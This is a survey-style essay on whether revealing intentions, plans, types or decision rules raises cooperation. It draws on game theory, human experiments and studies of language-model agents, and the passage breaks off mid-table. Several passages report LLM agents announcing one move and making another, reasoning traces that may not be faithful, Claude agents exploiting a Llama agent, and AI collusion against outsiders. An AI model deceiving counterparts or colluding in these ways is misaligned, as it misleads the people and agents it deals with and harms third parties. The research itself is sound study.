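# When Does Revealing an Agent's Intentions Increase Cooperation?

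## What can be revealed, and how cooperation is measured

Two parties who would both gain by cooperating often fail to, because each worries that the other will take advantage. One remedy is for them to reveal beforehand what they plan to do, what they want, or how they are thinking about the choice. Economists and psychologists have studied this in the laboratory for decades, mostly by letting people exchange messages before a simple game. AI agents can in principle also reveal things that a person cannot, such as the program that picks their moves. Disclosure sometimes raises cooperation, sometimes changes nothing, and sometimes only shows one side how to exploit the other.

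Most of the research starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Under the payoffs in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

Revealing the same intention can lead to mutual cooperation or to exploitation, depending on the other player's strategy. Suppose one player will cooperate whatever happens, and the other can see this. The philosopher Peter Danielson designed programs for such a situation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes how they fare. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with anyone who would cooperate in return, so it cooperates with the unconditional cooperator and both earn 3. A "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only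 with players who would defect if it defected, so it defects against the unconditional cooperator, earning 5 and leaving the other with 0.

### Six things an agent can reveal

The effect of revealing intentions depends heavily on whether the counterpart (the other player) can check what it learns. Disclosures range from cheap talk, a message that doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, binds nobody and can't be checked before play, to verified disclosure, where the information comes from a source that the agent cannot falsify.

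The simplest thing to reveal is a planned action. An agent's intention is what it plans to do, which may differ from what it announces and from what it does. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied these differences by having language models write a private plan, make a public announcement, and then choose an action. The counterpart sees the announcement and later the action, but never the plan. Game theorists have tests for when the counterpart should believe the announcement even without seeing the plan.

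A promise obliges a player to do what they said they would do, whereas a player who only announces a plan can change it without wronging anyone. The other player cannot check a promise in advance but usually finds out afterwards whether it was kept. Agranov's *Communication in Games*, a review of experiments on messages before play, describes a game where this can fail, because chance can leave the first player with a low payoff whatever the second player did. The first player may then mistake a broken promise for bad luck.

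A player's type is a lasting disposition. A selfish player cares only about its own points, while a conditional cooperator cooperates if it is confident enough that its counterpart will too. Both types are common. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications of one experiment, with more than 7,000 observations, and found that conditional cooperation was the main pattern and free-riding was frequent. A player's own description of its type is weak evidence, because a selfish player has an incentive to claim to be a conditional cooperator. Past choices are better evidence, and an experimenter can supply a record of them that the player cannot alter. The counterpart must still infer the player's type from those choices.

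An agent can also show its reasoning. For a language model, this means showing its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. The counterpart may read the whole trace and still not know whether it is faithful, that is, whether it states the considerations that produced the action. Shi and colleagues caution that the private plans in their own data are generated text and may not reflect the computation behind the choice.

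An agent can also reveal its goals and private values, such as its reservation price, the worst price at which a buyer or seller would still accept a deal. The counterpart normally can't check these, and the agent often gains by misstating them. Disclosing them can still help. Agranov reports an experiment in which two players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, and each had private information about how much was at stake. They tended to exaggerate, but talking still helped them coordinate.

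The fullest disclosure is the agent's whole decision rule, the program that determines what it does against each opponent. If the counterpart can read the program, work out what it does and be sure the agent will run it, the counterpart doesn't have to take anything on trust. Revealing only an intention gives less assurance, because the agent may still drop the intention when doing so benefits it. Real software seldom offers access to the full decision rule. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that agents may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), or may know little more than that they come from the same model family or company.

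### The standard games

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The exact numbers can change as long as a lone defector earns the most, followed by players who both cooperate, players who both defect, and a lone cooperator. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an early experiment on the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, in which two colleagues played it a hundred times in a row.

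The stag hunt, or assurance game, looks similar but poses a different problem. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who is hunting the stag, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the partner will do. If the partner joins in with probability *p*, hunting the stag is worth 4*p* on average, which beats the certain 3 only when *p* exceeds 3/4. Information about the partner's plans can therefore solve the whole problem if the hunter believes it.

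In the trust game, the first player receives some money and may send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player then returns as much or as little as they like. If the first player receives 10 and sends it all, the second player holds 30, and if they return 20, both have gained. A selfish second player returns nothing, so a first player who foresees this sends nothing. Only the second player can exploit the other, so the second player's intentions are the ones that need revealing.

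The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each member decides how much of a private endowment to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor larger than one but smaller than the number of players, then shares it out equally. With four players, 10 tokens each and a factor of 2, each token in the pot returns half a token to every player, so the group gains and the contributor loses. Everyone ends with 20 tokens if all contribute everything and with 10 if nobody contributes, but a free-rider among three full contributors ends with 25 while they get 15 each.

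Any of these games can be one-shot or repeated, and repetition changes the incentives. Players can't reward or punish each other's choices when no round follows, so selfish players who know which round is last have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. In practice, though, people in long games tend to keep cooperating until near the end. When another round is always possible, even selfish players can gain by cooperating. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect in every later round, and let δ be the chance that each round leads to another. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) and defecting now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more.

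The effect in the laboratory is large, at least among experienced players. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. They estimate that, in a dilemma with a somewhat weaker temptation to defect than the one above, raising the chance of another round from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation in the opening round from about 20% to 81% among players in their fifteenth repeated game, but only from 49% to 62% among players in their first. If repetition or experience differed between the two arms of a disclosure trial, researchers could easily mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of disclosure.

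### How much confidence a cooperator needs

Many people care about more than points in the one-shot dilemma. A player might, for example, feel as bad about defecting on someone who cooperated as about losing 4 points. Here is what each choice is worth to that player and to a purely selfish one.

| Choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (either player) | 3 | 0 |
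| Defect (selfish player) | 5 | 1 |
| Defect (player who feels a loss of 4) | 1 | 1 |

Let *p* again be the chance that the other cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3*p*. For the player with the felt loss, defecting is worth 1 whatever the other does, so this player cooperates once *p* reaches 1/3. The felt loss in effect turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. More generally, a player with a felt loss of *g* points cooperates only if *p* is at least 1/(*g* − 1). With a loss of 3, *p* must be at least 1/2, and a player with a loss below 2 will not cooperate even if the other is certain to.

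The selfish player defects whatever they believe about the other player. Defecting is worth 1 + 4*p* to them and cooperating 3*p*, so the advantage of defecting is 1 + *p*, which grows as the other player looks more cooperative. But the selfish player does care what the other player believes. If a message raises a conditional cooperator's belief from just below 1/3 to just above it, the selfish player's payoff rises from 1 to 5. The selfish player will therefore want to send whatever message a sincere cooperator would send, which is the basic problem with disclosures that nobody can check.

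I should not be taken for granted, however, that talk works by changing beliefs.

 

Talk can also raise cooperation in other ways. In Hoenow and Pourviseh's (2024) *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, 216 villagers in northern Namibia played a public goods game. Groups that discussed the game face to face beforehand contributed much more than groups that did not talk, but their expectations of one another's contributions barely changed. Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that norms about keeping commitments may explain this. In terms of the table, discussion may have increased the felt loss and left *p* unchanged. Groups that chatted about an unrelated topic before learning of the game also contributed more, but the increase was smaller, so part of the effect of talking in such experiments does not come from revealed intentions.

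### Three outcomes, and the people outside the game

"Cooperation went up" can refer to the cooperation rate, the joint gains, or how those gains are divided. The cooperation rate is the share of choices that are cooperative. Joint gains are the sum of what all parties earn above what they would get with no deal. In the dilemma, mutual defection gives the pair 2 points and mutual cooperation gives them 6, a joint gain of 4. When one player defects on a cooperator, the pair earns 5, a joint gain of 3. Exploitation therefore scores three-quarters as high as mutual cooperation on joint gains, even though the exploited player ends up worse off than if both had defected.

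The measures can move in opposite directions. Imagine a population that is half selfish players and half conditional cooperators with a felt loss of 4, whose members meet at random and play once. Without disclosure, a conditional cooperator has a 1/2 chance of meeting another, which is above the threshold, so suppose they all cooperate. Half of all choices are then cooperative, and conditional cooperators earn 1.5 points on average while selfish players earn 3. If everyone can see everyone else's true type, conditional cooperators cooperate only with each other. The cooperation rate drops to a quarter, and the average payoff across the population falls from 2.25 to 1.5, but conditional cooperators now earn 2 and selfish players 1. Disclosure lowers cooperation and joint gains but ends the exploitation. If only a fifth of the population were conditional cooperators, none of them would cooperate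 without disclosure, and disclosure would raise both cooperation and joint gains.

Agents without hostile intent can still fail to achieve joint gains. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests language models in a setting where a model loses nothing by helping others. Its analysis searched the private thoughts that the models wrote before acting for the language of defection, such as statements about withholding help. GPT-4.1-mini's thoughts showed very little outright defection (0.3%), but it still got poor results because it was not competent enough at the task.

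Shi and colleagues report the clearest case of unequal gains. Five agents split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each to order the expensive dish. Each earns 3.00 if all order the cheap dish and 2.00 if none do. In a group of one Llama agent and four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 on average and each Claude agent earned 2.62. The Llama agent ordered the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish regardless. Together the five earned about 10.5, slightly more than the 10 they would have earned if everyone had ordered the expensive dish. When the Llama agent spoke last, after hearing all four others, its average fell to −0.10.

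Honesty is not a proxy for any of the three outcomes either. When Claude and GPT agents shared a table, they soon learned to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. Their stated trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but their payoffs stayed at 2.00. Groups of only Llama agents announced expensive orders, placed cheap ones, and earned 2.99.

Human players divide the gains unevenly as well. Agranov describes an experiment in which a group of three needed one volunteer for a costly task and one member could send a message first. Senders mostly said they would not volunteer, another member usually volunteered instead, and the sender kept the entire gain.

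None of these measures includes effects on people outside the game. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "collusion" for AI systems cooperating in ways that other people have reason not to want, as when sellers jointly keep prices high. In an auction experiment that Agranov reviews, bidders could chat beforehand and pay one another afterwards, and the winner paid the seller nothing in over 70% of the auctions.

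## Announcing a planned move before play

Every game with cheap talk has a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker talks at random and the listener ignores every message. The listener is right to ignore random messages, and a speaker who is ignored may as well talk at random. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that people who share a language seldom behave this way. Listeners instead start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

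### Two tests of an announcement

Suppose Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together in a town with three equally good restaurants, and Susan tells Roberto that she is going to the second one. If she thinks he believes her, she will want to go there, because she will expect to find him there. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out when the listener believes it. Susan's message is also self-signalling, which means that she wants Roberto to believe it only if it is true. If she were really going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her, because she would end up eating alone. A message that passes both tests is highly credible, so Susan's announcement is enough to get them to the same restaurant.

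In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish player's message "I will cooperate" is not self-committing, because defecting always earns the speaker more. It is not self-signalling either, because even a speaker who plans to defect wants the other player to cooperate.

If both players instead feel a loss of *g* points when they defect on a cooperator, as in the previous section, that outcome is worth 5 − *g* to them. An announcement of cooperation is then self-committing when *g* is above 2, but self-signalling only when *g* is above 4. Between these values, conscience can give players a reason to keep their word, but the announcement still gives listeners no reason to believe it. A player who has decided to defect still prefers to be trusted, because 5 − *g* is more than the 1 point from mutual defection.

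### Aumann's stag hunt

The game theorist Robert Aumann drew attention to this gap in 1990 with a stag hunt in which each player earns the following.

| Choice | If the other hunts the stag | If the other hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt the stag | 9 | 0 |
| Hunt hares | 8 | 7 |

In Aumann's version, unlike the one in the previous section, a hare hunter does slightly better when the other hunter goes after the stag, because they don't have to compete for hares.

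Let *p* be the chance that the counterpart hunts the stag. Hunting the stag earns an expected 9*p* points, and hunting hares earns 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. The stag is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 7/8. A message announcing the stag is self-committing because a player who is sure that the counterpart believes it earns 9 points by hunting the stag and only 8 by hunting hares.

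Announcing a plan to hunt the stag is not self-signalling, because a player who intends to hunt hares also gains from announcing it. Suppose a player thinks her counterpart has a 50% chance of hunting the stag if she stays silent and an 80% chance if she announces that she will hunt it herself. Both figures are below the threshold at which she would hunt the stag, so she hunts hares either way, but the announcement raises her expected payoff from 7.5 to 7.8. Aumann concluded that players will announce the stag whatever they intend to do, so the announcement conveys nothing about their intentions and an agreement to hunt the stag is not self-enforcing.

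The weak point of this argument is that only a player who doubts that her announcement will be believed has a reason to lie. Speakers who know that listeners usually believe announcements will hunt the stag, and speakers who know that listeners are usually sceptical will hunt hares, so the listeners will be right in either case. The payoffs don't determine which of these patterns a group of players will fall into.

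According to *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007), Joseph Farrell held that listeners should believe any self-committing statement about the speaker's plans, while Aumann required the statement to be self-signalling as well. Farrell conceded that Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker chooses her move before her message, but he thought the matter much less clear if she talks first and decides afterwards.

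The question matters outside the laboratory, for example when one firm proposes to a rival that both cut output to raise prices. Each firm wants the other to cut output whether or not it plans to cut its own, so the proposal is not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin point out that competition law nevertheless discourages such conversations, and that experiments generally support the concern behind this, that talking helps firms collude.

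### Tests of the conjecture

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's argument on students in Barcelona. In each of ten periods, players had a randomly chosen partner. One completed the sentence "I intend to play" on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose a move. Charness used three versions of the stag hunt, in which hunting the stag was worthwhile only if a player was sufficiently confident that the partner would hunt it too. The confidence required ranged from 2/3 to 7/8.

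Without messages, both players hunted the stag in 16% of pairings. With messages they did so in 86%, and the rate was about the same in all three versions. Senders said they would hunt the stag 95% of the time and did so in about 95% of those cases, so a receiver who believed them earned as much as possible.

Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. In one treatment, senders had to record their own move before writing the message, and everybody knew this. In the same version of the game, both players hunted the stag in 13% of pairings without messages, in 38% when the sender chose a move before writing, and in 88% when the message came first. The last two treatments had the same payoffs and the same kind of message. Charness suggests that fixing the move first makes it easier to notice that senders would say "stag" whichever move they had chosen. Results varied widely among the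 six groups in the move-first treatment, however. Two hunted the stag almost throughout, two soon gave it up almost entirely, and two remained mixed. With so few groups, the strictest statistical test could not distinguish this treatment from having no messages.

An experiment at the University of Manchester produced results much closer to Aumann's prediction. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had both players announce their intentions at the same time by computer, over ten rounds with a new opponent each time. The experiment used two games, and in both, each player earned 1,000 if both took the risky choice. In the first game, the safe choice paid 800 whatever the opponent did, so a player who meant to take it had nothing to gain by lying. In the second, the safe choice paid 900 if the opponent took the risky choice and 700 otherwise, which gave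 such a player a reason to lie.

Messages raised the share of pairs who reached the 1,000-point outcome from 2% to 70% in the first game, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in the second. Players announced the risky choice about equally often in both games (86% and 81%), but when both players had announced it, both took it on 137 of 148 occasions in the first game and only 32 of 130 in the second. The second game is also a little riskier, since it requires a confidence of 7/8 instead of 4/5. That probably explains little of the gap, because play in the two games was very similar without messages.

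In a third game, Clark and colleagues had the safe choice pay 900 if both players made it and 700 if the opponent took the risk. A player planning the safe choice therefore wanted the opponent to know it, which made announcements credible by Aumann's standard. Players mostly kept their agreements, but only about half of the announcements were for the risky choice, and pairs mostly settled on 900 each. So players can use honest announcements to coordinate on the worse of two outcomes, particularly when the better one pays only slightly more.

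### One speaker or two

Charness's senders kept their word, although the Manchester players had broken theirs under similar payoffs. To find out why, Charness ran the second Manchester game in Barcelona with one-way messages. Both players took the risky choice in 84% of pairings, compared with 18.5% in Manchester. The payoffs cannot explain that difference. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, but the Barcelona experiment also used paper instead of computers and different students, so the cause is still unclear.

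Two-way messages can also work better than one-way messages. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, compared the two in a game with the same payoffs as the first Manchester game, where a player choosing the safe option has no reason to lie. In the second half of the experiment, players never reached the efficient outcome without messages, but they reached it in 53% of cases with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages.

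| Experiment | Does a player who chooses the safe option gain by lying? | Who announces | Both take the risky choice, no messages | Both take the risky choice, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | No | Both | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | No | Both | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | Yes | Both | 5.5% | 18.5% |
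| Charness, three games combined | Yes | One player | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, second Manchester game | Yes | One player | Not run | 84% |

Aumann's conjecture fails as a general rule, because announcements worked very well in Barcelona even though liars stood to gain. But in Manchester, agreements became far less reliable when only the payoffs changed. In both places, most players responded sensibly to the people around them. In Barcelona, about 95% of senders who announced the stag then hunted it. In the second Manchester game, a player needs to be 87.5% confident that the other will make the risky choice for that choice to be worth making. After both Manchester players had announced the risky choice, they made it only about half the time, so players who distrusted the agreement were right.

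When players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, they do so more often if only one of them announces a plan. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but each prefers a different event. Agranov reports an earlier experiment by Cooper's group in which pairs coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 55% when both announced a plan and 95% when only one did. When both speak, each tends to name their own favourite, so the plans conflict. When only one speaks, the listener does better to accept the proposal than to spend the evening alone, and the speaker gets their preferred event.

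The effect of an announcement also depends on whether both players benefit from the efficient outcome. Agranov describes an experiment in which announcements were highly effective in a stag hunt that rewarded both players for reaching that outcome, but had little effect in another that rewarded only one of them.

### Free discussion in social dilemmas

Charness included a prisoner's dilemma to check whether the Barcelona students simply felt bound by what they had written, and found that they did not. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time but then cooperated in only about one case in ten, as did the receivers who read those announcements. Both players cooperated in 2 of 90 pairings. The announcements were unreliable, but these figures don't show how much they changed behaviour, because Charness did not run the dilemma without messages.

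Other experiments did make that comparison, and Agranov concludes from them that messages limited to intended actions have little or no effect in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. In one of these experiments, group members had private information about what contributing would cost them. Efficiency increased when they could chat freely in writing, but not when they could only select a message about their intended contribution or their costs.

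Free talk has a large effect on cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 effect sizes from experiments going back to the late 1950s. On average, communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (*d* = 1.01). If cooperation scores follow a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than roughly 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. It did not differ reliably between groups that talked before a repeated dilemma and those that talked during it.

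These figures are much weaker evidence about revealed intentions than about talk in general. People in a free discussion can also explain the game to each other, argue about what is fair, make promises they would feel bad about breaking, and form an impression of their partners' character. They can state a plan in writing as easily as aloud, so the large gap between face-to-face and written communication must come mostly from something other than stating plans. Agranov reports that groups who talked by video in a public goods experiment cooperated as much as groups who met in person. Groups with only an audio link cooperated significantly less, though they could announce the same plans.

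Balliet also found that talk had a stronger effect in larger groups. Agranov observes that one would expect the opposite if talk worked mainly by reducing each player's uncertainty about what the others will do. The meta-analysis supports letting people talk, but it does not estimate the effect of announcing an intention by itself.

In *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?*, Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024) asked 144 people in Potsdam what they expected their partners to do before and after talking. Participants first played a prisoner's dilemma without communication. They then chatted freely by computer with a new partner for five minutes and played again. They learned the results only at the end. At three points they said whether they expected their partner to cooperate and how certain they were, on a scale from a blind guess to complete certainty.

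| | No chat | Chat announced, not yet begun | After the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who cooperated | 44% | – | 64% |
| Players who expected cooperation | 56% | 76% | 86% |
| Average certainty | 70% | 77% | 89% |

Players' expectations that their partner would cooperate rose by 20 percentage points before the chat and by another 10 during it. Most of the added optimism therefore came from knowing that there would be a conversation. Certainty rose more during the chat than before it. Some of that rise may just reflect greater optimism, since players who think their partner is more likely to cooperate will also report higher certainty. Bruttel and Petrishcheva compared the certainty answers with answers to a standard question about the partner's chance of cooperating, and they attribute at least 4 percentage points to a real gain in certainty. Because every participant first played without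 communication, practice could also account for some of the changes.

Players were more certain after the chat, but they overestimated how often their partners would cooperate. 86% expected cooperation and only 64% cooperated, so at least 22% must have expected their partner to cooperate and defected anyway. Greater certainty was associated with less cooperation among players who expected defection. It was associated with more cooperation only among players who expected cooperation, and only in the game with a chat.

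The Potsdam results differ from those in the Namibian villages, where discussion raised contributions while expectations hardly moved.

### Announcements between language models

Two studies from 2026 tested messages between AI agents. Experimenters can replay a game between such agents with one message removed or altered, which they cannot do with people.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran about 19,200 ten-round games with four small open-weight models. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, each in six settings such as business or international relations. In half of the games, each agent wrote one non-binding sentence before every round, and both agents saw the two sentences before choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, messages had the following effects.

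| Prisoner's dilemma | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative choices | 58.6% | 82.1% |
| Both cooperate | 42.2% | 72.3% |
| One defects on a cooperator | 32.7% | 19.5% |
| Both defect | 25.1% | 8.2% |
| Average payoff per agent and round | 2.34 | 2.74 |

Messages increased cooperation and joint gains and made one-sided defection less common. In the stag hunt, the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose from 55.9% to 82.5%. This version is a much easier test than Aumann's, because an agent needs to be only 1/3 confident that the other will cooperate for cooperating to be worthwhile.

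Reassurance about intentions probably doesn't explain most of these gains. Lorè and colleagues also used a game called Harmony, in which cooperating pays more whatever the counterpart does. An agent in that game doesn't need to know the counterpart's plans, yet messages raised cooperative choices from 70.5% to 89.9%, nearly as large an increase as in the dilemma. The largest gains came from two models, Qwen and Granite, that behaved strangely without messages. About 92% of Qwen agents and 83% of Granite agents changed their move after every round, even in Harmony, and messages mostly stopped this. In the dilemma, cooperation rose from 44% to 91% for Qwen, but by only about 10 percentage points each for Gemma and Falcon, which had been steadier.

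Lorè and colleagues tested the role of content by recalculating each model's next move in recorded games with a different text in place of the partner's message. They measured how likely the model was to switch moves between rounds, not how likely it was to cooperate. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. A few irrelevant facts, such as "grass is green", reduced it by 7.4 points when the prompt labelled them as unrelated text, but increased it by 8.2 points when the prompt presented them as the partner's message. Qwen therefore responded both to the content and to who had apparently sent it. For Falcon, the unrelated text reduced switching about as much as the real message. For Gemma and Granite, the latest real message made almost no difference compared with no message, although it led to less switching than irrelevant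 text attributed to the partner. Even irrelevant text can evidently make some models switch less, so a test of announced intentions needs a comparison with irrelevant text as well as with no message.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used larger commercial models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini). In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, with payoffs ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. Any attack ended the game, and the agents did not know how many periods there would be. Without communication, 65% of 80 games ended in an attack. When the agents could send public messages, 42.5% of games ended that way. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini, 40 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5. Sonnet never attacked in either condition.

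The content of the messages is unlikely to explain the drop in attacks, because agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and nearly all attacks came in the first (51 of 52 without communication and 33 of 34 with it). The entire reduction therefore happened before any agent had read a message. Composing a message cannot explain the difference, since agents filled in a message field in both conditions. But only in the communication condition did they know that their counterpart would see it. The Potsdam players also became more optimistic before their conversation began, although the models' behaviour may reflect a change in the wording of the prompt instead of any comparable expectation. Later messages could hardly reduce attacks further, because agents that got through the first period peacefully almost never attacked afterwards, with or without communication.

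In Chupilkin's games, both agents attacked at once in 27 of the 80 games without communication but in only 7 of the 80 with it. Attacks on a counterpart that was doing nothing did not become rarer, occurring in 25 games without communication and 27 with it.

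## Showing what a player meant when actions can go wrong

In the experiments described so far, every move was carried out as the player chose it. Outside the laboratory, a colleague who means to help may fall ill, and a firm that keeps to an agreement may appear to have broken it. Such accidents matter most in repeated games, where players respond to what their partner appears to have done. Suppose two players use tit-for-tat, where each cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last move. If one player's cooperative move is accidentally carried out as a defection, the partner defects in the next round and the first player retaliates in the round after that. They continue to take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern, even though both meant to cooperate at the start.

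The partner would have no reason to retaliate if they knew what the first player had meant to do. That information can be useful even after the move, unlike the announcements in the previous section.

### Accident or betrayal?

A player who sees a defection has to estimate how likely it is to be an accident. Suppose the partner intends to cooperate 80% of the time, and one move in eight comes out as its opposite. In 1,000 rounds, the partner intends to cooperate 800 times, and 100 of those moves come out as defections. The partner intends to defect the other 200 times, and 175 of those moves come out as defections. The player sees 275 defections, and 100 of them, about 36%, are accidents.

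The share of accidents depends heavily on the partner. If the partner intends to cooperate with probability *q*, the share is *q*/(7 − 6*q*), which is 73% when the partner intends to cooperate 95% of the time but only 12.5% when they intend to half the time. A player has to watch for several rounds to learn which kind of partner they have, and errors distort what they see in those rounds too.

A simple rule does not solve the problem either. If a player forgives every defection, the partner has no reason to cooperate, but punishing every defection means punishing accidents too. To punish only deliberate defections, a player must be able to see the partner's intentions.

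The main experiments on this question used a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the partner a fixed benefit. With a benefit of 3, each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator loses 2. Each round has a 7/8 chance of leading to another, so a game lasts eight rounds on average. The computer reverses each move with probability 1/8.

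Suppose the partner plays the grim strategy, cooperating until either player defects and then defecting in every later round. When players see only the resulting actions, two grim players have a 49 in 64 chance of getting through a round without an accident, so their cooperation usually collapses within a few rounds. A player can expect 3.27 points over the whole game by playing grim, but 3.49 by always defecting. When players see intentions and respond only to those, accidents no longer end cooperation. The expected score is then 7 points for playing grim and 3.25 for always defecting, so the best reply changes from defecting to cooperating.

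In practice, a player will not know whether the partner plays grim or always defects. The table gives the share of grim players, in a population of these two types, above which playing grim earns more than always defecting.

| Benefit to the partner (cost 2) | Intentions hidden | Intentions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Grim never earns more | 29% |
| 4 | 57% | 14% |
| 8 | 19% | 5% |

These thresholds are only a rough guide, because real players can use more forgiving strategies. But when the benefit is 3 and intentions are hidden, no other strategy sustains cooperation among selfish players, because the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching) is for both to always defect.

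### When the computer shows the intention

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* reports an experiment at Harvard in which a computer sometimes reversed players' moves. When cooperating gave the partner a benefit of 8, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when one move in 16 was reversed, and 59% when one in eight was. In the noisy games whose payoffs could support cooperation, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 63–77% of the time, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. An estimated 65% of players in noisy games used strategies that looked back more than one round, compared with 28% in games without errors. One would expect both differences if players were trying to work out what their partner had meant.

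In *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), the computer showed each player their partner's intended move and both players' actual moves after every round. This is verified disclosure, because players could not alter the computer's reports. In one comparison condition, players saw only the actual moves, and in another there were no errors. The 338 participants played a series of games with changing partners, with a benefit of either 3 or 8. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last four games of each session.

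| Benefit to the partner | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions shown | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Showing intentions significantly increased cooperation at both benefit sizes, bringing it to about the level in games without errors. The remaining differences from those games are small enough to be chance. First-round cooperation also rose over the session when players saw intentions or games had no errors, but not when intentions were hidden.

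The comparison is limited because Rand and colleagues took the hidden-intentions results from the earlier Harvard experiment, so the groups played at different times. Also, only 84 people played with intentions shown. The earlier results seem solid, though, since another team later reproduced them almost exactly with players at Caltech.

To infer players' strategies, Rand and colleagues calculated which mix of 17 candidate strategies best explained the choices, allowing for occasional slips. With a benefit of 3, the most common were grim and tit-for-tat strategies that responded only to intentions (26% and 20%), followed by always defecting (18%). 77% of players with a benefit of 3 and 69% with a benefit of 8 ignored how the partner's moves came out. When a partner's intention and actual move differed, players' next move matched the intention 82% of the time.

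A minority of players considered both what the partner intended and what the partner did, in ways that depended on the payoffs. With a benefit of 3, about 15% used a strategy that treated accidental defections as real ones and gave no credit for accidental cooperation. With a benefit of 8, about 19% retaliated only if the partner meant to defect and did. Rand and colleagues suggest that generosity is worthwhile when there is more to gain from cooperation. They also suggest that players using the harsher strategy may dislike falling behind even by accident, or may fear that the partner expects retaliation and will defect first.

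Players also needed less memory when they could see intentions. With a benefit of 8, 81% of players' cooperative strategies depended on at most one previous round when intentions were visible, compared with 77% when there were no errors and 43% when intentions were hidden. The figures for a benefit of 3 were similar.

Cooperators gained the most from disclosure. With a benefit of 3 and hidden intentions, always defecting earned the most, an estimated 3.7 points per game, compared with 3.0 for grim and 2.4 for tit-for-tat. When intentions were shown, the versions of grim and tit-for-tat based on intentions earned 5.5, more than the 4.1 from always defecting. Defectors still did slightly better than before because they met more people willing to cooperate at first.

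People may also need to see the error as something that happened to the player. In a follow-up with 96 online participants, half read that the computer might change a player's choice, and half read that each choice was a lottery with the same odds. They then rated how intentional a defection was on a seven-point scale. When the player had chosen to cooperate, the rating was 2.27 in the first version and 3.33 in the second.

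### When players state their own intention

A partner usually has to take a player's word for what they meant. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) studied this with 312 people in Nottingham, using the same error rate and chance of another round. In half of the sessions, players had to send a message with each move that said, in effect, "I chose to cooperate" or "I chose to defect". The partner saw the message and the move that was actually carried out only after making their own choice for that round. The messages were cheap talk, like an AI agent's reasoning trace when nobody can tell whether it is faithful.

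The benefit of cooperating was either 3 or 4. With a benefit of 4, cooperation can be an equilibrium even when intentions are hidden, but it is risky because always defecting earns more than playing grim if half of the other players play grim and the rest always defect. The table shows how often players intended to cooperate.

| Benefit to the partner | Measure | No messages | Messages |
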